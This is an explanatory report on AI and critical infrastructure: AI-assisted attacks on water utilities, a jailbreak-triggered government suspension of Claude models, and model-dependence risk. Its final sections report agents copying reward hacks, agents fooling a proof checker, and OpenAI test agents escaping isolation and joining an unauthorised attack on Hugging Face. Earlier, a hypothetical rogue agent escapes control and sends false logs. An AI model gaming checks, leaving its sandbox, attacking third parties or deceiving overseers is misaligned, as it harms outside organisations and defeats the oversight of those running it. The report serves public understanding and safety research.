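In late July 2026 a cyberattack targeted operational technology at more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, according to state officials cited in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026). By the end of August at least 12 states were responding to suspected Iranian attacks on water systems. The FBI's alert concerned controllers that utilities had connected to the internet, and officials advised utilities to disconnect such equipment where feasible and use better passwords. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), a CyberScoop opinion piece by Franklin Kramer and two co-authors, says that about 80% of American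 water systems lack basic cyber hygiene and that the attackers exploited this weakness.

Federal agencies had been tracking a similar campaign since March, by a group they believe is linked to Iran. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) explains that the group didn't need to exploit a software flaw, because the exposed controllers accepted ordinary connections. The intruders copied files from the controllers and altered the data on operators' screens. Anyone with the right software could have done the same in 2016. Attackers in such cases got in through open connections, though AI, if they used it, may have saved them time.

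Attackers have begun to use AI against this kind of equipment. In August the NSA, CISA and other American agencies warned that hackers were using AI to target Siemens controllers (Kovacs, 2026, *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors*). According to an industry coalition's account of CISA's warnings, attackers had AI write scripts, then aimed them at devices that were exposed to the internet or running outdated software (summarised in The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*).

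The best-documented AI-assisted intrusion into a utility is the January 2026 break-in at the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area of Mexico. The same unknown intruder also broke into several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. The security firm Gambit recovered a large amount of the intruder's material and asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to study the part about the utility. Dragos examined more than 350 items, mostly malicious scripts that AI had written. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how the intruder used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and write the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data.

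The intruder had not set out to attack industrial systems and showed no real knowledge of them. While exploring the utility's office network, Claude found a server that linked that network to the industrial systems, identified the server's purpose, and rated it a valuable target. Claude then researched the product and tried a long list of passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder got into the operational technology.

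AI gave the intruder speed and some industrial knowledge. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program for the intruder and kept improving it during the attack. Dragos estimated that this reduced days or weeks of work to hours. The techniques were old and public. Dragos concluded that current models gave attackers no new abilities specific to industrial systems, though they made such systems easier for an intruder to notice. That conclusion predates the Booz Allen test and describes what investigators had seen attackers do, which may lag behind what models can do.

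The case provides little evidence about open weights, since both companies' models were closed. If anything, it shows that the safeguards on a closed model can fail too. It also shows that an ordinary defence can be effective, since the attack on the industrial side got no further than a login page.

A third case bears more directly on who controls the model. OpenAI banned accounts connected to the Iranian group known as CyberAv3ngers in October 2024. IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026) reports that the security company Recorded Future found the group now runs AI tools on its own infrastructure. The group was still targeting industrial controllers in late October. It may be connected to an Iranian unit that France blames for tampering with refrigeration controllers at more than 700 shops, which caused fires and ruined food worth tens of millions of euros.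 Recorded Future has not tied the group's servers to that attack, and neither the attribution nor the damage shows what AI contributed.

Moving AI tools in-house makes account bans less useful, but it doesn't prove that the group uses open weights, because software on a private server can still send requests to a commercial model. The spread of ARTEX, an open-source hacking agent, doesn't prove open-weight use either. Recorded Future found it on nearly 3,000 servers, twice as many as a month earlier, but ARTEX is the program that directs a model, and publishing such a program is a separate decision from publishing the model's weights.

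American agencies have since described this kind of attack as a current problem. Monitum OT's *FBI warns attackers use autonomous AI against infrastructure and government* (2026) reports the FBI's warning that hackers had been using autonomous AI tools, under human direction, against government and critical infrastructure since at least October. Industrial Cyber Brief's *CISA warns AI hacking frameworks are speeding up attacks* (2026) summarises a CISA guide that advises organisations to keep fixing known flaws and weak configurations, because the tools look for these.

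### The dispute over marginal risk

Whether a developer should publish a model's weights depends on its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds to what attackers could do anyway. In terms of the probability $p$ of a successful attack on a given system, this is

$$\Delta p = p_{\text{with the model}} - p_{\text{without it}}$$

Much of the disagreement is about what attackers could do without the new model. They would still have search engines, public hacking tools, accounts on closed models and every open model already published.

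People who think $\Delta p$ is small can make a good case from the attacks so far. The attackers reached American water systems through exposed controllers and poor passwords, and the intruder in Mexico managed with commercial products. Open models are also less reliable than closed ones. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, finds that Kimi K3 lags behind the best closed models more in reliability than in knowledge. It has more trouble keeping a long operation going, recovering from setbacks and turning partial progress into a confirmed result, all of which an attack on a utility requires.

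Those who think $\Delta p$ is large argue that attackers' lack of knowledge has protected industrial plants until now. Many people can reach a badly secured controller, but few know which change would damage the process it controls. A model can supply some of that knowledge, as Claude did in Monterrey, and an open model can do so without any company monitoring its use. One expert quoted in TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* said that larger attack groups were already using open models to build their own models for cyberattacks. Research by the security company XBOW, reported by CyberScoop, suggests that cheaper mid-range models, some open and some closed, may become a greater long-term threat than the frontier models that get most of the attention.

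Cost limits how many targets an attacker can try. In AISI's comparison, a long attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was much less capable on the range, so these are not prices for the same result. But an attacker who doesn't care which utility gets hit can accept a high failure rate if each attempt costs about a dollar. Small utilities have been protected partly because they weren't worth an attacker's effort, and cheap models weaken that protection even if they never match frontier models.

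A developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk for every release while the overall risk keeps growing, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Kimi K3 completes six more steps than GLM-5.2 on a corporate range, which may seem tolerable, and its successor will look just as tolerable compared with Kimi K3. It would be more sensible to ask what attackers could do if no open model of that ability existed, at least when assessing the first one to reach a dangerous level.

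But open models also benefit defenders and utilities. AISI notes that an organisation can run one privately, adapt it to its own tasks, and pay only for computing. A utility can ask such a model about its network diagrams or unpatched equipment without sending that information to anyone. According to Help Net Security, the security company Kaspersky worries that industrial firms are entering such problems into public models, and that the accumulated knowledge will eventually help attackers. A local model avoids this. No supplier can withdraw it, and it stays the same until the utility decides to change it, which suits operators who need weeks to test an update.

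Most of these benefits don't require the most capable model. A utility that wants help with its maintenance manuals can use an open model from last year, whose weights are already public and whose risks nobody can undo. The dispute is therefore about publishing models that are much more capable than those attackers can already download. Among defensive uses, a stronger model clearly matters mainly for finding new flaws in complicated software, which many small utilities could not use it to do. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026), a project to help poorly resourced operators of essential services, those operators are unlikely to adopt AI-powered defences at all.

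This is a reason to delay publication, at least for models with strong hacking skills. Developers can't undo a premature release, but they can hold back the weights for six months and publish them later with more evidence about the effects. Delay disadvantages researchers and smaller companies, and it achieves little if a competitor publishes an equivalent model in the meantime. So far, though, no public evidence shows that an open-weight model was decisive in an attack on a utility, and operators could already fix the weaknesses that have helped attackers.

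### Project Watershed 250

The American government has focused its response on the operators. On 31 August 2026 it launched Project Watershed 250, a six-month pilot that gives Texas water utilities free cybersecurity and AI tools. *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (Sabin, 2026) lists thirteen participating companies, including Microsoft, Google and Dragos. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and CISA are the federal partners, and the Texas Cyber Command oversees the work. The White House had been planning the pilot for months before the summer attacks.

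The companies look for weaknesses at each utility and help to fix them. DiMolfetta (2026), in *White House launches water cybersecurity pilot in Texas*, reported that the project would stress-test utilities and could become a national model. Fixing these weaknesses lowers $p$ in the risk formula for the utility, whichever model the attacker has. For example, taking a controller off the internet protects it from attackers using an open model, a closed model or no AI. The pilot runs until about the end of February 2027 and has no published results yet.

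Kramer and colleagues, writing in CyberScoop, call the effort well intentioned but doubt that it deals with the underlying problems. About 45,000 American water systems serve 3,300 people or fewer, and many of them have neither security staff nor money to hire any. The EPA also lacks clear authority to impose broad cybersecurity rules on water systems. It tried to impose them in 2023 by reinterpreting existing regulations, but gave up after industry opposition and legal challenges. A bill from Senators Amy Klobuchar and Adam Schiff would set tiered standards and provide $600 million a year. Divided equally among the roughly 50,000 systems, that would be about $12,000 each per year, enough for some equipment and training but far too little for a full-time specialist.

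A free assessment helps only if somebody keeps acting on it after the companies leave. The number of industrial devices exposed to the internet was still growing in October, even after the summer's attacks (Geller, 2026, *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow*). The Institute for Security and Technology is looking at remedies that need less upkeep, including a "Cash for Clunkers" scheme to replace equipment that nobody can patch and a "Day Without Internet" drill in which a utility practises running by hand. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours (cited by The IT Nerd).

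## Withdrawing a model that others depend on: the June 2026 suspension

An organisation that uses a model on somebody else's servers can lose access to it overnight without any attack or technical fault. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for all customers that evening, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

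### Three days from launch to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable to the public and Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and that the government had not objected.

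Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says it first threatened export controls around that time.

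The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, a Glasswing partner and one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got past its safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about another subject, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent.

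Accounts of the next day differ. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Officials say they had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Amodei had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. The models were still running when the 90 minutes ended. The formal, binding order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and customers lost access by about 10 p.m., less than five hours later, with almost no warning.

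The order covered only foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it (a "deemed export"). Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by blocking all users.

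Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) judged its first changes inadequate, according to an official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), and Anthropic had to make more. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos again. The group numbered more than 100 and included federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over Mythos access for its other partners, including those abroad.

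### The dispute over the jailbreak

The government gave its reasons mostly through unnamed officials. One told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were better protected, perhaps within weeks. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos in their talks.

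Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that the flaws it had seen the model find this way were minor and already known. It argued that if withdrawing a model over so narrow a bypass became the general standard, no developer could release anything. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

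Anthropic later tested the claim that the jailbreak exposed capabilities other models lacked. Several less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. If these results are right, the jailbreak added almost no risk, because attackers could get the same help from other models.

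These are the company's own tests, but some outsiders agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and saw Amazon's report through Anthropic, said the researchers had asked the questions an ordinary defender would ask. A group of security experts also wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same weakness. On the published evidence, this jailbreak did not justify a complete shutdown. The government may have had better evidence that it kept secret, although it gave Anthropic no details in its letter.

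The eventual fix was fairly small. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Anthropic might have avoided most of the disruption by sending all security-related requests to the older model from the first day, while it worked on the classifier, but it is unknown whether officials would have accepted that.

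### Government power over releases

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI that required very little and set up voluntary testing of the most capable models before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) puts the period of early government access at up to 30 days. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. According to Axios, Sacks was responsible for the disclaimer because he feared that licences would entrench the largest companies.

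The June directive relied on older powers. According to Bloomberg's account, summarised in PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, the letter cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Breaking the order could bring criminal as well as civil penalties. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that these powers were never designed for a model that people use over the internet, and that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". American courts have also treated published code as protected speech. Anthropic complied, so no court has ruled on whether the order was lawful.

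An order can change how a whole industry behaves even if it might not be upheld in court. One person familiar with the events called the result "a de-facto licensing regime", and an official told Axios that any model at Mythos level or above would have to go through the administration. In early July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was on hold while the company had daily technical talks with officials.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, faster reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The law firm Steptoe describes these commitments as conditions of Fable's return, although Anthropic presents them as partly existing practice and partly its own proposals.

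Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It rates how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says Amazon's finding would have scored very low on the first two. A shared scale would make a repeat of the June dispute less likely, but it only helps to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to restrict. Neither the scale nor the list of commitments gives customers a notice period or specifies what should happen to essential services if a model is restricted.

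### What customers lost

Anthropic had deployed Fable to "hundreds of millions of people", but most had hardly used it. Anthropic's other models kept working, so customers could usually switch to Opus 4.8 without changing supplier.

Some companies did this automatically. Cosmic, which sells software for managing website content, wrote in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that it had moved every agent and workflow from Fable to Opus 4.8 with no downtime. Cosmic was promoting its own service, but the claim is plausible, since redirecting a request can be as simple as changing the model's name in a settings file.

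Finding every such request is harder. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned clients that sales platforms, coding tools and internal agents might be calling the models without anyone having chosen them, because some products adopt the newest model automatically, and that a replacement might need its own validation or regulatory review. The research company Gartner advised clients to decide case by case rather than rely on Anthropic's automatic fallback, and to pause any work that could not tolerate lower quality or different safety behaviour. A slightly different model poses little risk in a website's text generator, but it may cause an agent with authority over equipment to use its tools differently.

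There are no public figures on how many customers left. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought in July that OpenAI was gaining users because of uncertainty over access to Fable, though by then the uncertainty was about whether Anthropic would keep Fable in its subscription plans.

No infrastructure operator or Glasswing partner appears to have publicly reported harm from the suspension. Al Carns, a British MP, came closest when he said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable. Nolan names no hospital and reports no interrupted treatment. Glasswing partners lost a tool for finding flaws, but they already had reports of more flaws than they could fix.

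This is weak evidence that infrastructure can safely lose a model. Operators often do not disclose failures, and three days is too short for a utility to build a model into its operations. A better test would be the withdrawal of a model that hundreds of operators had used for two years, after the staff who knew the manual procedure had left. For OT, the more modest immediate lesson came from BankInfoSecurity's *Mythos Shutdown Contains a Message* (2026), which reported that security experts had been telling defenders for some time that they did not need Mythos.

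The political reaction was strongest abroad. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. An American utility could complain to its own government, but a French or British one had no say in a decision made in Washington.

### Why shared failures are worse

The suspension was a common-mode failure because every organisation that used Fable lost it on the same evening. A simple calculation shows that such a simultaneous loss would be rare if organisations lost access independently.

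Suppose that 50 utilities each lose their AI assistant on 2% of days. The expected number without an assistant is 50 × 0.02, or one a day, however the failures are related. If the failures are independent, the probability that ten or more utilities are affected on the same day is

$$P(N \geq 10) = \sum_{k=10}^{50} \binom{50}{k}\, 0.02^{k}\, 0.98^{\,50-k} \approx 5 \times 10^{-8}$$

That is about one day in 55,000 years. If all 50 use one provider, and its outages are the only cause of failure, all 50 lose their assistants together on 2% of days, or about seven days a year.

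Dividing the utilities equally among several independent providers gives results in between:

| Arrangement | Average number down per day | Days with 10 or more down | Days with all 50 down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 independent systems | 1 | 5 in 100 million | Practically never |
| Five providers | 1 | 9.6% | 3 in a billion |
| Two providers | 1 | 4% | 0.04% |
| One provider | 1 | 2% | 2% |

With five providers instead of one, days with ten or more utilities down are more common, because any of the five can fail and each failure disables ten utilities. Losing all 50 at once becomes extremely rare. Which arrangement is safer depends on how many failures a region can handle at once. If neighbouring utilities and contractors can support ten utilities but not 50, five providers are much safer than one.

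Real failures are rarely either independent or perfectly linked. Two providers may rent servers from the same cloud company, for example. If any two utilities' failures have correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of the number down on a given day is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}$$

With 50 utilities and a 2% failure rate, the standard deviation of the number of failures is about 1 when $\rho$, the correlation between any two utilities' failures, is zero and 7 when it is one. A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to 2.4. A weak link between every pair of utilities therefore makes bad days considerably worse, and the effect grows with the number of utilities.

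### What changing vendor can and cannot do

A second supplier is the obvious protection. If each of two suppliers fails independently on 2% of days, a utility that can use either loses both on 0.04% of days, or about one day in seven years. This would have worked in June, since OpenAI's and Google's existing models were still running.

It is less reliable against government orders. The leading American developers all answer to the same government, which delayed GPT-5.6 in the weeks after it stopped Fable. A utility that wants protection from such orders could keep an open-weight model on its own machines, though that model would probably be less capable.

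A second supplier also protects less against wrong answers than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a job-application screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same developer, or with the same architecture, tended to make similar mistakes. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

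Goel and colleagues similarly found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable. Later that year, Jiang and colleagues reported in *Artificial Hivemind* that different companies' models often gave very similar responses to questions with no single right answer. Likely causes include overlapping training data and similar training methods, although these studies don't establish how much each contributes.

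This matters when an operator uses one model to check another. Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. If their errors were independent and random, they would agree on the same wrong answer about 0.3% of the time. Now suppose the second model is wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong (an invented figure), and they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. They would then agree on a wrong answer for 3% of questions, about nine times as many, and the operator would see models from two suppliers confirming each other's answers.

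All of this research used models that developers have since replaced, and none of it tested them on utilities' work. Today's models make fewer mistakes on such tests, but if the trend has continued, the mistakes that remain are more likely to be shared across models. A physical check, such as a second pressure gauge or an engineer who looks at the pump, is a better safeguard than another model because it doesn't share a language model's training.

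### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The suspension did little visible damage, so an earlier failure better shows what losing a shared component can do. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, its program for detecting cyberattacks. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that other people depend on. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed procedures, and banks, broadcasters and some American emergency call centres had system outages.

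In its root cause analysis, CrowdStrike traced the crash to a mismatch between two parts of its software. The update used 21 input values, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20. The program tried to read the missing value from memory it should not have accessed, and because Falcon ran in the most privileged part of Windows, the whole computer crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not fix machines that had already crashed. Staff had to restart many of them by hand and delete the update file.

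Many customers had chosen to run an older version of Falcon so that others would discover any problems first. That choice did not apply to this type of update, which went to everyone at once. With a staged rollout, CrowdStrike would have sent it to a small group and checked for problems before sending it to the rest. If the first group had contained 1% of the machines that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. The fault would have been obvious within minutes, because those machines would have stopped responding. CrowdStrike later adopted staged rollouts for such updates and gave customers more control over when they receive them.

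A staged rollout of a new AI model would catch a fault that appears quickly and visibly. It would be less likely to catch slightly worse advice about one rare alarm, since that alarm might not occur during the rollout.

Suppliers and governments could also withdraw a model in stages. They could stop accepting new customers first, then cut off most existing users, and cut off hospitals and utilities last, after giving them a few days to switch. Attackers with existing accounts might also keep their access for longer, so this approach suits a doubtful threat better than an attack in progress. The government restored Mythos in stages, beginning with a list of known American organisations. If a similar list had been in place on 12 June, some of them might have kept access throughout.

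The two incidents also differed in how deeply customers had integrated the product. Falcon could disable a whole computer, while most software that called Fable could call another model. An agent that controls equipment and has no tested alternative would be closer to Falcon.

### Preparing for dependence

On 3 December 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, an American policy institute, published *Load-Bearing*, a paper that treats dependence itself as the problem. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) compare AI with the internet connections that utilities began adding in the 1990s, which have exposed the utilities to attacks ever since. They note that AI and infrastructure now depend on each other, because data centres need power, water and telecommunications. They also expect AI to replace workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in when it fails.

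They propose applying established methods for making technology resilient before AI is too deeply embedded to change. They address federal and state governments as well as companies, and argue that current investment in AI is large enough to pay for these measures. In *From Code to Concrete*, Bob Kolasky, one of the three, had earlier called for "mapping, hardening, and stress-testing" the systems behind AI. For a utility, mapping would mean listing every product that calls a model, including those a vendor has added. A stress test could be as simple as switching the model off for a day. The June suspension supports the case for both, because companies had to search for hidden connections to Fable after it was withdrawn.

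The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, alongside the existing 16. Its paper *The Invisible Backbone* uses four tests that CISA has proposed. The tests are whether a sector provides common functions, whether its disruption would be debilitating, whether existing rules leave risks unmanaged, and whether it would benefit from coordination with government. The proposed sector would include models, data centres, specialised chips and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. Designation would give the sector a lead agency, which the group thinks should be CISA, and access to federal help such as threat intelligence and incident response.

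The second test is the hardest to meet on present evidence. The group cites a 2024 survey in which 64% of federal employees used AI at least several times a week, but frequent use doesn't show that work would stop without it. Losing Fable for almost three weeks was evidently not debilitating. It might be debilitating to lose every leading model for that long, but nobody has tested this.

Former officials quoted in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* raised practical objections. Matt Hayden, who worked on infrastructure security at the Department of Homeland Security, expected agencies to fight over who would lead, as they had when the space industry sought the same status. He also noted that CISA's director can already add individual companies to existing sectors under ANCHOR-CI, a programme the department launched in July. Kolasky expected the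 government to designate companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic eventually, but warned that existing sectors vary widely in how they function.

Designation would mainly help protect AI companies from attackers. It would not by itself have prevented the June shutdown, because the government ordered it. At most, it might have given officials a list of essential services to consult first.

### When the developer cannot switch a model off

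Fable went offline within hours because Anthropic still controlled it and obeyed the order. In October, Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab examined the case of an AI system that had escaped the control of the company running it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut such a system's electricity fast enough.

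They set out six increasingly drastic steps. Companies would first try to detect the problem, then revoke the system's passwords and network access, and then shut down the model. If those steps failed, the data centre's operator could close the facility, the government could force network companies to disconnect it, and finally a utility could cut its power. In June the government needed only the third step, shutting down the model.

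The paper describes a hypothetical case in which that step isn't available. A mid-sized firm licenses a closed model, retrains it for hacking and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The original developer has no control over this version. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, creates new accounts for itself and sends the firm false logs. Officials would then have to find the right building and establish their legal authority to act. Even cutting the grid connection might not stop the agent, because backup power kept data centres running when they lost grid power in two recent events.

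Colgan and colleagues think a court order against the companies involved is the more realistic route, though it takes time. They also accept that cutting the power wouldn't work if the agent could copy itself elsewhere faster than officials could respond. Their paper analyses law and engineering through a hypothetical case, so it can't show how likely such an escape is. They criticise existing proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision.

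## Running agents in large numbers: the Hugging Face break-in and the swarm experiments

The runaway agent in the Brown University paper was hypothetical, but a milder case had already occurred. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that much AI software relies on for models and data. No human had told them to join. OpenAI discovered its part in the break-in a week after Hugging Face had locked the agents out.

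Developers mostly test one agent at a time, and such tests can miss what many agents will do. Part of the problem is arithmetic. If each of $n$ agents has the same small probability $q$ of doing something dangerous, independently of the others, the probability that at least one does it is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

Suppose the chance $q$ that an agent does something dangerous in a single run is one in 10,000. A tester who runs one agent 100 times has a 99% chance of seeing no dangerous act, but an organisation that runs 20,000 agents has an 86% chance of at least one. Agents may also copy each other, in which case $q$ rises for every agent that sees another misbehave.

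### Cheating among agents that share their work

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured this copying in 17 experiments at Harvard Business School, recording their designs and predictions in advance. The experiments used six commercial models, five from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. They included 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. GPT-5.6 Luna accounted for four-fifths of that total.

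Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests to run on its code. One test contained a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Under the instructions, the agent was not allowed to change or bypass the tests, and had to stop and explain if it could not finish. An honest agent therefore submitted code that failed, or reported the faulty test. A cheating agent passed the faulty test by breaking the rules, for example with code that recognised the test's input and returned the wrong answer needed to pass. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

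Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's code. The record marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it did not. What an agent saw in the record greatly affected its behavior.

| What the agent saw (GPT-5.6 Luna) | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
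| An accepted cheat, with a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| An accepted cheat that an audit had later reversed | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An unmarked cheat, with a warning from an honest agent | 20% |

These figures come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The 94% and 4% come from teams in which the cheats arose naturally, and some problems may have made every agent more likely to cheat. To control for this, Vaid planted cheats in some records but not others. With one accepted cheat in the record, 96% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, up from 44% with none. GPT-4.1 cheated 86% of the time with a planted cheat and 9% without one, while the figures for GPT-5.6 Terra were 58% and 17%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted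 cheat. That may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Being in a team made little difference by itself. In teams of 256 with an empty record, 2 of 159 agents cheated. Vaid's first teams had a 33% cheating rate before the record contained anything to copy, but Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone got the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

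Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. The AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. One likely reason is that agents can learn from even a rejected cheat how to pass a test that honest code can't pass. Deleting rejected work from the record might therefore prevent more cheating than labelling it as rejected, but Vaid has not tested this.

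The cheating also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record the first time. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap almost disappeared (39% against 32%).

### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread from one agent. Each agent could see its six neighbours' code from the previous round, without labels showing whether it had been accepted or rejected. One planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later.

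The planted agent had only six neighbours, so it can't have caused all of that 11%. Vaid confirms that some agents cheated before any neighbour had, and found in a separate experiment that seeing six honest teammates fail led 14% to cheat. The 44% and 2% may also overstate the influence of one neighbour, because cheating neighbours are more common in later rounds and on problems where agents are more likely to cheat anyway. On one problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

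Whether a cheat keeps spreading depends roughly on

$$R = k \times s$$

where $k$ is the number of agents that see each cheat and $s$ is the share of them that copy it. Above one, each cheat leads to more than one new cheat. In an experiment with unmarked cheats, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. If six agents see each cheat, $R$ is about 4.6 with no warning, 0.9 with one and 0.15 with two. Real spread is slower, since neighbours overlap and some agents would have cheated anyway. But the formula shows why an organisation should care how widely its agents can read each other's work. A cheat that only 15% of agents copy dies out when six see it and spreads when 20 do.

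Vaid supplied the first cheat in most of these experiments, but in a Google DeepMind swarm of 100 agents, one agent found its own way to fool the software that checked mathematical proofs. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the system automatically added every accepted proof to a library that all the agents used, so agents looking for good methods found fraudulent ones. The swarm soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

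### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents also had some tasks that nobody could complete honestly. From 7 July 2026 the company ran a large test of its models' hacking skills, in which each agent had to break into a piece of software using one particular flaw. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't allow a break-in.

The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff wrote it with a colleague from Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other and from the internet, but the isolation failed. About 1,200 agents found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, mostly about ways to cheat.

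Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers. Their reasoning logs show that they expected the scoring software to reject answers obtained that way, so they looked for information about the scoring, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face. The attack could not have helped them, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had got its answer.

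When the attack began, 533 agents were already established on the board, and more than 90% of them joined the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that paused because its instructions did not cover harming real infrastructure, then continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Other agents refused to take part, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data.

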